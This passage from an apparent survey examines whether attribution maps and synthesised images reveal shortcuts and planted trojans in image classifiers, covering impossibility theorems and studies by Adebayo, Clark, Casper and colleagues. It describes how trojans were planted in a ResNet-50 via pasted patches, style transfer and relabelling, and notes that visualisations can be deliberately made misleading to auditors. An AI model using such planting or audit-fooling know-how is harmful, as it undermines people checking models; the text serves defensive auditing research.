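Two possible score curves for a single cue of strength x show why the proof works. The early curve rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays at 1. The late curve stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1 at x = 1. For a photograph with x = 1 and a baseline with x = 0, both curves give the cue an attribution of 1. If the cue in the photograph is weakened to 0.6, the early curve still gives 1, but the late curve gives 0.2. The attribution depends on the difference between the curve's values at the photograph and the baseline, while the user wants to know how the score changes near the photograph. Redrawing the rest of the curve can therefore produce any attribution without changing the part near the photograph.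 For example, if the late curve started at 1, dropped to 0 and then rose as before, the attribution would be zero, and a user would miss a cue on which the score depends.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because a straight line has the same slope near the photograph as everywhere else. It also does not apply to questions about very small changes, which the plain gradient answers exactly. At x = 1 the gradient is 0 for the early curve and 2 for the late one. The early curve has levelled off there, so its gradient does not show that removing the cue completely would lower the output by one point.

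Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on altered inputs. With the two curves, a few tests at intermediate strengths would be enough. For a photograph, this is an intervention test with several edits, such as fading the tag, removing half of it and removing all of it.

### What the best possible image reveals

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove similar results for synthesised images. They assume a perfect search, which favours the method because real searches usually find only local peaks. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest scores, along with both scores, and can use any rule to predict the score of a new image.

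Guessing halfway between the highest and lowest scores is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the first theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the user knows only that the function is a neural network. According to the second, no rule can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether a new image's score is closer to the highest or the lowest.

The proof uses the early and late curves, which are both lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, with the same scores there. The curves have flat stretches, but a slight slope would make each peak unique. At x = 0.5, the early curve gives 1 and the late curve gives 0, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The construction can start from the peak and trough of any function, so for every function that a user decodes correctly, there is another with the same visualisation for which the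 same rule fails.

Extra knowledge about the function helps less than one might expect.

| What the user knows about the score | What the highest and lowest images guarantee |
|---|---|
| It comes from a neural network, trained or not | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It consists of linear pieces, or never falls as the inputs rise | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is convex, meaning that it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points | At best, an error of a quarter of the range |
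| It cannot change faster than a known rate | A useful prediction only if the rate is low |
| It is linear in several inputs | An exact prediction in some cases only |
| It is linear in one input, or constant | An exact prediction |

The known limit on the score's rate of change has to be very tight. If the score rises from 0 to 1 as x does, and changes by at most 1.1 points per unit of x, its value at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. With a limit of 2 points per unit, both the early and the late curve are possible again.

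Visualisation cannot recover the weights of a linear score when each input has its own upper limit. If object and arm can each range from 0 to 1, then 2 × object + arm and object + 2 × arm both have their highest score, 3, when both cues are at 1, and their lowest, 0, when both are at 0. The highest and lowest images and their scores are therefore not enough to tell which cue has the larger weight. This pair is a counterexample to Geirhos and colleagues' claim that a linear score of two inputs is recoverable whenever its lowest image is the empty one. Their theorems still hold, because the error only means that visualisation fails in one more case. They add that a penalty on the image can make a linear function predictable again, which is why the limit on length in the dumbbell example made it possible to recover the weights 2 and 1.

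Geirhos and colleagues expect their argument to extend to collections of the highest-scoring real photographs, because two functions can agree on their top five or ten photographs and differ elsewhere.

### Worst cases and the networks people train

Finding a shortcut is easier than predicting the score of every possible image, because it only requires knowing whether a feature such as an arm raises the score. If the synthesised image is a true maximum of the search's objective, removing the arm would not improve that objective. To that extent, the argument that optimisation isolates causes is sound.

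The guarantee applies to the synthesised image, though, and photographs may be different. Suppose that

score = 2 × object + ReLU(object + arm − 1.5)

where the search can raise both cues to 1 but neither exceeds 0.7 in any photograph. The arm then adds nothing to the score of any photograph, because the two cues never sum to more than 1.4. At the peak, removing the arm lowers the score from 2.5 to 2. The synthesised image correctly shows what the function does at full strength and still raises a false alarm about how the classifier treats photographs.

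Both sets of theorems concern the worst case, so a method without a general guarantee may still work on most of the networks people train. In response to this objection, Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which ordinary training could plausibly produce. They regard the question of how often this happens as open. People who see synthesised images can predict better than chance which of two photographs will activate a neuron strongly. This does not contradict the theorems, because the way people interpret the images may suit the networks in those experiments. Geirhos and colleagues know of no way for a user to tell beforehand whether it will suit a new network.

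A network that minimises its training error perfectly can follow either the early or the late curve. The proof uses different training labels for each, so a researcher who knows the training data might be able to rule one out. That would take enough photographs with the cue at intermediate strengths, which a collection with only bare dumbbells and fully visible arms would not provide. Bilodeau and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the structure of trained networks may help, but in their experiments on image data the attribution methods performed close to chance.

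Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisation to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it. They also show that someone with access to a network can deliberately make its visualisations misleading, so an outside auditor should not rely on them.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that when two features rise and fall together in the data, no method can always rank one above the other, be faithful to each network, and give the same ranking after retraining. Suppose that the dumbbell and the arm have equal strength in every training photograph. The scores 2 × dumbbell + arm and dumbbell + 2 × arm are then identical on all of them, so training could produce either. A faithful ranking would put the dumbbell first in one network and the arm first in the other. It is still possible to establish what one particular network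 uses, but a developer who finds no reliance on arms in one network should repeat the test after retraining, even if the photographs have not changed.

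## Tests of attribution maps on planted cues

The theorems about attribution maps describe the worst case, so they do not establish how the maps behave on the networks people usually train. To measure this, researchers can plant a cue in the training images of one class, confirm by intervention that the network relies on it, and check whether the maps reveal it. They also compute maps for networks that do not rely on the cue, to measure false alarms as well as misses.

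### Networks with a known fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues: a small hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical striped bands, and a blurred background. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and hand radiographs, which the network sorts into five stages of development from infancy to after puberty. In the hand radiographs, the tag marked the stage just before puberty.

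To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they calculated its spurious score:

spurious score = P( the network answers j with the cue added | it did not answer j before )

where j is the class tied to the cue. If a network assigns 100 untagged radiographs to other stages, and adding the tag moves 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85. They counted it as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. They trained five networks for each condition, from different random starts.

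The spurious score uses an intervention to test whether a network relies on the planted cue, so the ground truth does not depend on any attribution map. But the cut-offs exclude networks with intermediate scores, such as one that changes its prediction for half of the tagged images, so the results apply only to very strong shortcuts.

### How well the maps matched the tag

The researchers tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image (50 in this study) and averages their gradients. Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass so that only positive signals get through each ReLU.

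They measured the similarity of two maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch and equals 1 when the images are identical. They called values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They then defined three measures.

| Measure | Maps compared | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
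| Known cue | The faulty network's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | The map reveals the cue |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and normal networks' maps of an image without the cue | A user who has only such images would notice nothing |
| False alarm | The faulty and normal networks' maps of an image with the cue | The map would mark the cue either way |

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal map. This variant is the easiest to interpret because it uses the same standard as the known-cue measure. The next table gives both measures for the tag.

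| Images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Faulty | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

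The maps of faulty networks marked the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution can confirm a visible cue that the user already suspects. But the maps of normal networks marked it too. The faulty network's map was closer to the ideal in eleven of the twelve comparisons, though often only slightly. The exception was the plain gradient for dogs, where the normal network's map was closer. A marked tag in a dog photograph is therefore very weak evidence that the network relies on it.

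Guided backpropagation had the highest values for both the faulty and the normal networks. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that such methods produce maps that do not depend on what the network's higher layers have learned. If so, guided backpropagation would tend to mark a crisp tag in any network.

On the blurred images, the known-cue measure fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 for all four methods. Adebayo and colleagues say this agrees with an earlier test by Zhou and colleagues (2021), in which attribution was also ineffective for cues that are hard to see. The values may be low partly because the ideal map marks the whole blurred area. A network could recognise the blur from a few places, such as the border between the sharp hand and the soft background, and a map that correctly marked only those places would score badly. Even a perfect map would not show that blur is the property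 that matters. The paper's appendix also reports a comparison with the ground truth under a different name, on which the blurred hand radiographs score between 0.49 and 0.92. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy.

### What two normal networks would score

The cause-for-concern measure covers the case of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. For the tag, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and from 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue.

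For three of the four methods, the figures do not support that conclusion. The researchers take high similarity between the maps of faulty and normal networks to mean that the maps give no warning, but the values for these methods were 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity on their scale. The maps looked quite different even when the image had no tag.

Interpreting that difference requires knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are, because networks trained from different random starts can produce different maps even when neither has a fault. If two normal networks also scored about 0.37, the difference would be ordinary variation and the maps would contain no visible trace of the shortcut. If they scored 0.8, the faulty networks' maps would be clearly unusual. The researchers had five networks of each kind, so they could have calculated that similarity, but they do not report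 it.

The false-alarm measure has the same problem. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.73 for the tag and was usually higher than the cause-for-concern measure. Adebayo and colleagues infer that the maps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn of a fault when the tag is absent. But all the images in the false-alarm comparison contain a tag, and a conspicuous object in the same place could make any two maps more alike.

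The conclusion about unknown cues may still be correct. An engineer usually has one network and nothing to compare it with. Even if she also had a normal network, she would not know to look for a tag from a difference between the two networks' maps of an untagged hand.

### Ratings from 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the maps on people. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues.

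Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw TCAV scores for named concepts, like those Kim and colleagues had computed for arms and dumbbells. Still others saw the training images that most influenced the network's answer, ranked by an estimate of how the error on a test image would change if a training image were given more weight. In a control condition, participants saw only the network's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

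| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty network, and only when warned, with a median of 2. One likely reason is that a TCAV score comes with the name of its concept, while users of a heatmap have to work out what the marked area means. But someone has to think of the concept before TCAV can test for it. In the researchers' automated tests, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those cues, but not the blur. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ reliably between faulty and normal networks. TCAV also gave no false alarms for the normal networks.

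The SmoothGrad heatmaps apparently made people more cautious about the faulty network. Among people who had received no warning, those who saw the maps gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both networks equally, so they may only have made people more cautious in general.

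A median on a five-point scale is also a coarse measure. The control participants who received a warning rated the faulty network higher than the normal one, although they had no explanation that could have misled them. Recommendations also measure detection only indirectly, because a participant might notice the cue, consider it harmless and still choose 3. The share of participants who mentioned the cue in the reasons they gave for their ratings would measure misses more directly.

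### Networks that a program can tell apart

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, published the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) made the comparison that Adebayo and colleagues left out. They tested whether explanations contain any information about a shortcut, whether or not a person can see it. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks from different random starts. They used integrated gradients to compute heatmaps for 70 networks of each kind, then trained a separate classifier on these heatmaps to tell faulty networks from clean ones. They tested this classifier on heatmaps of new images from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

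Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because the test networks are new to the classifier, ordinary differences between random starts cannot explain a higher accuracy.

The theory behind the score comes from information theory. Let P be the distribution of heatmaps from faulty networks and Q the distribution from clean ones, with both kinds equally common. The lowest average loss that any classifier can achieve, measured in bits, is

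minimum loss = 1 − D_JS(P, Q)

where D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If P and Q are identical, D_JS is 0 and the loss is one full bit, the same as for a coin toss. If they never overlap, D_JS is 1 and a perfect classifier makes no mistakes. Real classifiers seldom came close enough to this optimum for their loss to give a good estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

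The tests used two collections of computer-generated images, dSprites (simple flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid shapes). The planted cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image.

| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, images of other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% |
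| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% |

The heatmaps therefore contain information about the fault, even for noise, which, like the blur, has no definite location. The middle column is more surprising because its images neither contain the cue nor belong to the class tied to it, so there is no obvious reason for the maps to differ. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no sign of a fault in the corresponding 3dshapes maps, although the classifier was right almost every time.

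They also tested the measures of Adebayo and colleagues on two sets of artificial heatmaps. The ideal set marked the cue whenever a faulty network would use it, and the other set was pure noise. The known-cue measure was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, and the cause-for-concern measure was above 0.99 for both. Their own score was 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise. The high SSIM values for noise cast doubt on the fixed scale, which Adebayo and colleagues justify by pointing out that two unrelated natural images score below 0.005. Noise maps evidently score far higher in other collections, so an SSIM value means little without a baseline from the same images and the same kind of map.

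The result does not yet provide a method for finding unknown shortcuts. The classifier learned from 70 networks with exactly the fault it had to detect, so the cue was unknown only in that the test image did not have to contain it. An engineer who suspects a single network has no such collection. It would be more informative to train the classifier on networks with the square or the stripe and test it on networks with the noise.

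The classifier could also have learned to detect something other than reliance on the cue. The faulty networks were trained on altered images and the clean ones on unaltered images, and this alone may change the general texture of their heatmaps. Ruling this out would require training the clean networks on images that contain the cue just as often, but equally often in every class, so that it does not help predict the class.

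### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues included this kind of control in their 2026 study. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the tied version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark at the top. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it. The third version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version, with five random starts for each of five random splits of the data.

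The next table gives the AUC for separating dogs from cats, multiplied by 100, for networks trained and tested on each version.

| Training photographs | Tested on tied | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks with tied training learned the shortcut, since they did best when the watermark predicted the class and much worse when it did not. The networks with balanced training did about equally well on all three versions.

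Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test photograph with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, two versions of LRP with the settings of the 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, gradient SHAP and deconvolution. Gradient SHAP is closely related to integrated gradients, and deconvolution is an older method that passes positive signals backwards through the network. For each map, they calculated the relative importance of the watermark:

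RIW = (average importance per watermark pixel) / (average importance per pixel of the whole image)

The watermark covers about 12% of the pixels, so with an RIW of 2 it gets about 24% of the heat.

When Clark and colleagues pooled all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. The difference between tied and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%, although it was statistically significant for every method. If the maps mainly showed what a network had learned, the RIW should be much higher after tied training than after balanced training. An edge detector, which uses no network, also gave the watermark an RIW of about 1.8 on cats and 1.6 on dogs. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous something is in the picture. This is the main reason to doubt that heat on a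 copyright tag shows that a network relies on the tag.

The figure of 2% to 3% understates how well the maps show whether a classifier uses a watermark. Half of the photographs in that calculation have no watermark, and the large gap between marked and unmarked photographs accounts for most of the variation. Someone checking a classifier would be looking at a marked photograph. Among marked photographs alone, a rough calculation from the published means and standard errors suggests that the difference between tied and balanced training explains about 9% to 19% of the variation.

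The same figures allow a rough estimate of misses and false alarms. Suppose a user treats any RIW above some cut-off as a sign that the network relies on the watermark. The table below is for the epsilon version of LRP and assumes that the RIW values follow a bell curve.

| Training photographs | Mean RIW, marked photographs | Mean RIW, unmarked photographs | Marked photographs above 1.5 | Marked photographs above 1.8 |
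|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 1.9 | 1.2 | 96% | 67% |
| Balanced | 1.7 | 1.1 | 81% | 34% |
| No watermarks | 2.2 | 1.2 | 99% | 91% |

With a cut-off of 1.5, the user would miss the shortcut in 4% of the photographs, but would wrongly suspect the networks with balanced training in 81%. Raising the cut-off to 1.8 brings both error rates to about a third. These estimates are probably optimistic, because Clark and colleagues averaged each value over five networks, and single maps vary more. A user also couldn't choose the best cut-off without networks whose reliance on the shortcut is already known.

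### Did the other networks use the watermark?

The watermark affected even the networks trained without it, which have the highest RIW of all, so their maps should not all be counted as false alarms. Their AUC was 89.8 on photographs without watermarks, 87.1 on the balanced version, and 84.7 on the tied version, where most of the dogs had a watermark. This pattern would be expected if the unfamiliar mark shifted the networks' output slightly towards "cat" for any animal, because that shift would lower the AUC most when the marks are mainly on dogs.

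Heat on the watermark is therefore at least partly correct for these networks, if a map is meant to show what a network uses. The mark changes their answers, though it is not a shortcut, since they never had a chance to learn a link between it and a class. Its average RIW was 2.2 in networks that had never seen it and 1.7 in those that had learned it was uninformative, which is a plausible order. The training version explained 10% to 33% of the variation between these two groups, so what a network has learned has some bearing on its maps. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that neither the information in a feature nor its absence from training can be ruled out entirely as an influence.

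The networks with balanced training are a better test of false alarms because their AUC hardly depends on the watermark, though even they may use it as a suppressor. A direct test would measure how much the class score changes when the watermark is added to the same photograph. If the score barely changes but the map highlights the watermark, the map is clearly a false alarm. Clark and colleagues had each photograph with and without the watermark, so they could have plotted this change against the RIW, but they don't report it.

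Clark and colleagues also took the absolute values of the attributions, which discards their signs. They wanted a general measure of importance that does not favour one class, and many published heatmaps also use absolute values. Suppose two parts of the watermark get +3 and +3 in one network and +3 and −3 in another. The absolute values add up to 6 in both, but the watermark adds 6 points to the class score in the first network and nothing in the second. After tied training, the watermark should count mainly towards "dog", while a suppressor should have positive and negative parts that largely cancel out. Maps that keep the signs might therefore separate the networks better.

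The tests covered only one type of network and used the attribution methods' default settings. A search in October 2026 found no published reply to the study.

### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

Computers usually store a black pixel as 0 and a fully bright one as 1. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with this scale reversed. The reversed images contain the same information, and the networks learned just as well.

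Reversing the numbers changed the heatmaps a great deal. With the usual numbers, all five methods gave the light watermark more importance than the same area without it. With the reversed numbers, gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP gave it less, whichever photographs the network had trained on, and integrated gradients gave it less after tied and balanced training. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave it more.

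The formulas explain much of this. When the pixel values are reversed, the all-zero baseline in integrated gradients is white instead of black, so a light watermark differs little from it and receives little attribution. The epsilon rule, which is nearly the same as gradient times input, also assigns less importance to pixels with small values. The importance assigned to the watermark therefore depended on an arbitrary choice about how to store the image.

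This is also the clearest miss in the study. Their AUC confirms that the networks with tied training still relied on the watermark, but three of the methods marked its area less strongly than the same area in photographs without it. The brightest spot on those maps was elsewhere, so a user looking for it would have missed the watermark.

Clark and colleagues also changed the lightness of whole pictures instead of adding a mark. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the tied version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the tied version reached an AUC of 96.8 on that version but only 64.3 on the balanced one, so they relied heavily on lightness.

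For each map, the researchers compared the importance of the lightness channel with the average importance of the three channels. Every method except deconvolution gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of the training. After tied training, darkness was strong evidence for an animal, so a correct map should have given lightness more importance in the darkened pictures too. Deconvolution did give lightness more importance in both brightened and darkened pictures after tied training, and it showed no noticeable difference after the other two kinds of training.

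The exception suggests that multiplying by the pixel value causes part of the problem, since deconvolution does not do this. Clark and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, which also omits this step. But deconvolution did no better than the other methods at separating tied from balanced training in the watermark experiment, so removing the multiplication would not solve the whole problem.

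### Varying how often the cue appears

Comparing a faulty network with a normal one tests the maps at only two levels of reliance on the cue. A more sensitive test is to train several networks, each with the cue planted in a larger share of its training images, and check whether the maps assign the cue more importance. If the test images stay the same, the cue is equally conspicuous for every network, so any rise in its importance must come from the networks.

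*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a planted-cue experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers added a patch to training images of dogs and then to test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, it made up a growing share of the 10% of pixels rated most important. This is evidence that attribution maps depend on more than what is conspicuous. But the method combines an attribution map with a search for the training image that contributed most to the classifier's mistake. When more training images contain the patch, the search is more likely to select one that has it, which could contribute to the rise. The result may therefore not apply to ordinary heatmaps.

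In *Hide and Seek* (2026), the researchers planted a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, in anything from none to all of the training images. They measured reliance by the difference

Δ(s) = accuracy on images without blocks − accuracy on images with blocks at rate s

where s is the share of training images with a block. The difference is near zero when s is zero and becomes more negative as the network comes to depend on the blocks. To judge an attribution method, they correlated the average size of its attributions with the network's accuracy on images without blocks. The attributions should shrink as the network makes less use of the real content. But they calculated this correlation over only four values of s, and with four points even a correlation of 0.9 could easily arise by chance.

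Other researchers have combined many maps, because no single map is reliable. The method in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each photograph into meaningful regions and tabulates how much attribution each kind of region receives across the collection. According to the paper, the tables revealed planted shortcuts in only a small fraction of the images.

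A table of averages can still reflect conspicuousness, so it needs a comparison. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) makes this point about networks that detect AI-generated pictures. Papers in that field usually print a few maps, and a reader cannot tell whether the maps contain information about the network or just favour certain parts of every image. The paper's own test of ready-made attribution methods on such a detector had a negative result. The researchers limit this result to that task because several methods have beaten a random baseline in other researchers' tests on photographs of objects.

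*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a way to build the comparison into the analysis. The program divides every image into blocks, ranks them by attribution and compares the average rankings of three networks at a time. A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce such a result. These averages could detect differences as small and consistent as the one between tied and balanced training in the cat and dog experiment. But they require other networks for comparison, which someone checking a single purchased classifier may not have.

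## Tests of synthesised images on planted cues

A synthesised image might reveal a cue that nobody examining the network has seen, because, unlike a heatmap, it does not require a photograph that contains the cue. Researchers have tested this by planting cues in a network, synthesising images for the affected classes and asking people what the images show.

### Twelve trojans in one network

The main test is by Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted trojans in a ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network. A trojan is a planted link between a class and an unrelated cue, called the trigger. They altered some of the ImageNet photographs or changed their labels, then trained the network for two more passes through the dataset.

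| Type | Triggers | Share of photographs changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92% to 98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | About 1 in 1,500 for each trigger | 31% to 43% |

For a patch trojan, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, at a random position in a photograph and labelled the result "bullfrog". They blurred the edges of the patch so that the network could not simply learn to detect a sharp border. For a style trojan, a program redrew the whole photograph in the style of another picture, such as one of elephant skin. For a natural-object trojan, they changed only the labels, for example by labelling photographs that already contained a fork "cicada".

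The success rate is how often the trigger makes the network give the intended class on validation photographs. It confirms, without any synthesised image, that the network relies on the trigger. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one class of photograph. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. For these trojans, the researchers also added the trigger to photographs of other classes and kept the original labels, so that the network would learn the combination of trigger and class. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

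### What the participants recognised

Casper and colleagues compared nine ways of synthesising images. Two produce class images like those of the dumbbell, and two more produce images for neurons in the last layer before the class scores. The team chose the ten neurons whose output, when doubled, raised the intended class's score the most.

The other five methods look for something that changes the classifier's output when it is added to a photograph. The adversarial patch method adjusts the pixels of a small square until the network predicts the intended class. The robust feature-level adversaries method instead adjusts the internal activations of an image generator, which makes the patch look more like a real object. A variant retrains the generator itself. SNAFUE takes patches from a generator and searches 265,457 real pictures for ones that produce similar activations in the classifier.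 TABOR reconstructs a trigger while penalising its size, and its developers had used it mainly on triggers of a few pixels.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw images from all nine. For each trojan, a participant looked at ten synthesised images and chose which of eight options the images resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the published figures averaged by type of trigger.

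| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Class images, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Neuron images, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
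| Class images, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Neuron images, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best single method reached 47%. Seeing the images from all nine methods raised this to 49%, which is not a statistically significant improvement.

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a share k of participants recognise the trigger and the rest choose at random, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/8. A result of 47% then gives a k of 39%, so even with the best method, about 60% of participants did not recognise the trigger. For natural objects alone, the same calculation puts that share at 23%.

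But people who could not recognise the trigger did not always choose at random. None of the 100 participants who saw CPPN class images chose the right answer for elephant skin or wood grain, so those images must have led them to choose other options. In contrast, TABOR's images for the jellybean style looked essentially like noise, yet 45% of participants answered correctly. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like jellybeans than like the alternatives. They therefore don't count TABOR's 27% on styles as a success, and conclude that no method revealed the style triggers.

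The styles were among the most effective triggers in the network, with success rates of up to 100%, and the natural objects were the least effective. Participants nevertheless recognised the natural objects most often with the best methods and the styles hardly at all. How strongly a network relies on a cue is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will find it. A natural object such as a fork has a shape and a name, whereas a style covers the whole picture and leaves the objects in it unchanged. The comparison is not quite fair, because the answer options were words for the natural objects and pictures for the other triggers.

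The survey measures misses but not false alarms. Every question had a real trigger among its options and no "none of these" option. No group saw images from a network without trojans. The survey therefore doesn't show how often people would have reported a fork in the images of an ordinary cicada class.

The researchers also had CLIP answer the questions, to see whether a program could replace the participants. CLIP did worse than the participants, and some methods that worked better for people worked worse for CLIP. Its average confidence in the right answer was 21% for the Fourier class images, where people performed at chance, and 6% for the feature-level adversaries, where people did best. A system like DEXTER, which writes its report from captions of synthesised images, can therefore miss a cue because the captioning program misreads the images, though newer models may read them better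 than CLIP did.

### Two kinds of class image

Both kinds of class image maximise the same class score in the same network, but they differ in how the program represents the picture during the search. In the Fourier version, the picture is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and the search adjusts the strength of each wave. In the other version, a small second network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), calculates each pixel's colour from its position. The search adjusts the weights of this network, and the network most easily produces smooth areas with clear outlines. Each representation acts as a prior, because it determines which pictures the search can reach easily.

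Participants recognised the triggers far more often in CPPN images (97% for the smiley emoji, 83% for the fork and 73% for the green star) than in Fourier images (12%, 10% and 11%). The CPPN results show that the class score contained enough information to reveal all three triggers. The Fourier images either lacked the triggers or contained them in a form that few participants could recognise. A researcher who tested only Fourier images might have wrongly concluded that class images cannot reveal a trojan.

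Smooth areas and clear outlines suit an emoji or a star, but not every trigger. Only 1% of participants recognised the strawberry from the CPPN class images, and only 4% recognised the donut. The strawberry may have failed because it works only in photographs of red wolves. The search for a class image starts without a wolf, so a strawberry alone may add little to the "goose" score. However, most people recognised the green star, which has a similar restriction.

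The images for single neurons did worse (24%) than the class images under the CPPN prior (37%). Casper and colleagues suggest that the network represents a trigger by a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the ten neurons respond to unrelated things. This is a reason for caution about audits that inspect a few important neurons per class, such as Singla and Feizi's, although they used an adversarially trained network, whose neurons are easier to interpret.

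### Attribution maps for the same patches

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods. They pasted the patch triggers into 100 photographs, computed a map for each one, and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. These conditions favoured the methods, because an engineer would have such photographs only after the network had encountered the trigger. They used a simple edge detector as the baseline and ran the test on the ResNet-50 and on a network of an older type, VGG-19, with the same patches planted in it.

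Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient and four other methods were slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten, including integrated gradients and LRP, were not. Occlusion is also the closest of these methods to an intervention test. It may have done well partly because the triggers were compact patches of moderate size. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to struggle with very small cues, very large cues and sets of cues.

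As with Adebayo and colleagues' blurred backgrounds, a low correlation does not always mean the map is wrong, because the network may recognise the emoji by its eyes and mouth alone.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more with less data, because it needs no photographs with the trigger. That is an advantage, but the two tests do not show whether synthesis or attribution finds more cues. The attribution test measured how well a map matched a mask, and the synthesis test measured how often people chose the right answer. Participants did not see the maps. If they had, most would probably have noticed the emoji in the photograph itself, without needing the map.

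### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four trojans whose triggers the researchers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used them. One challenge was to beat 49% on the twelve known trojans with a new method, again judged by 100 people. The other was to name the secret triggers by any means.

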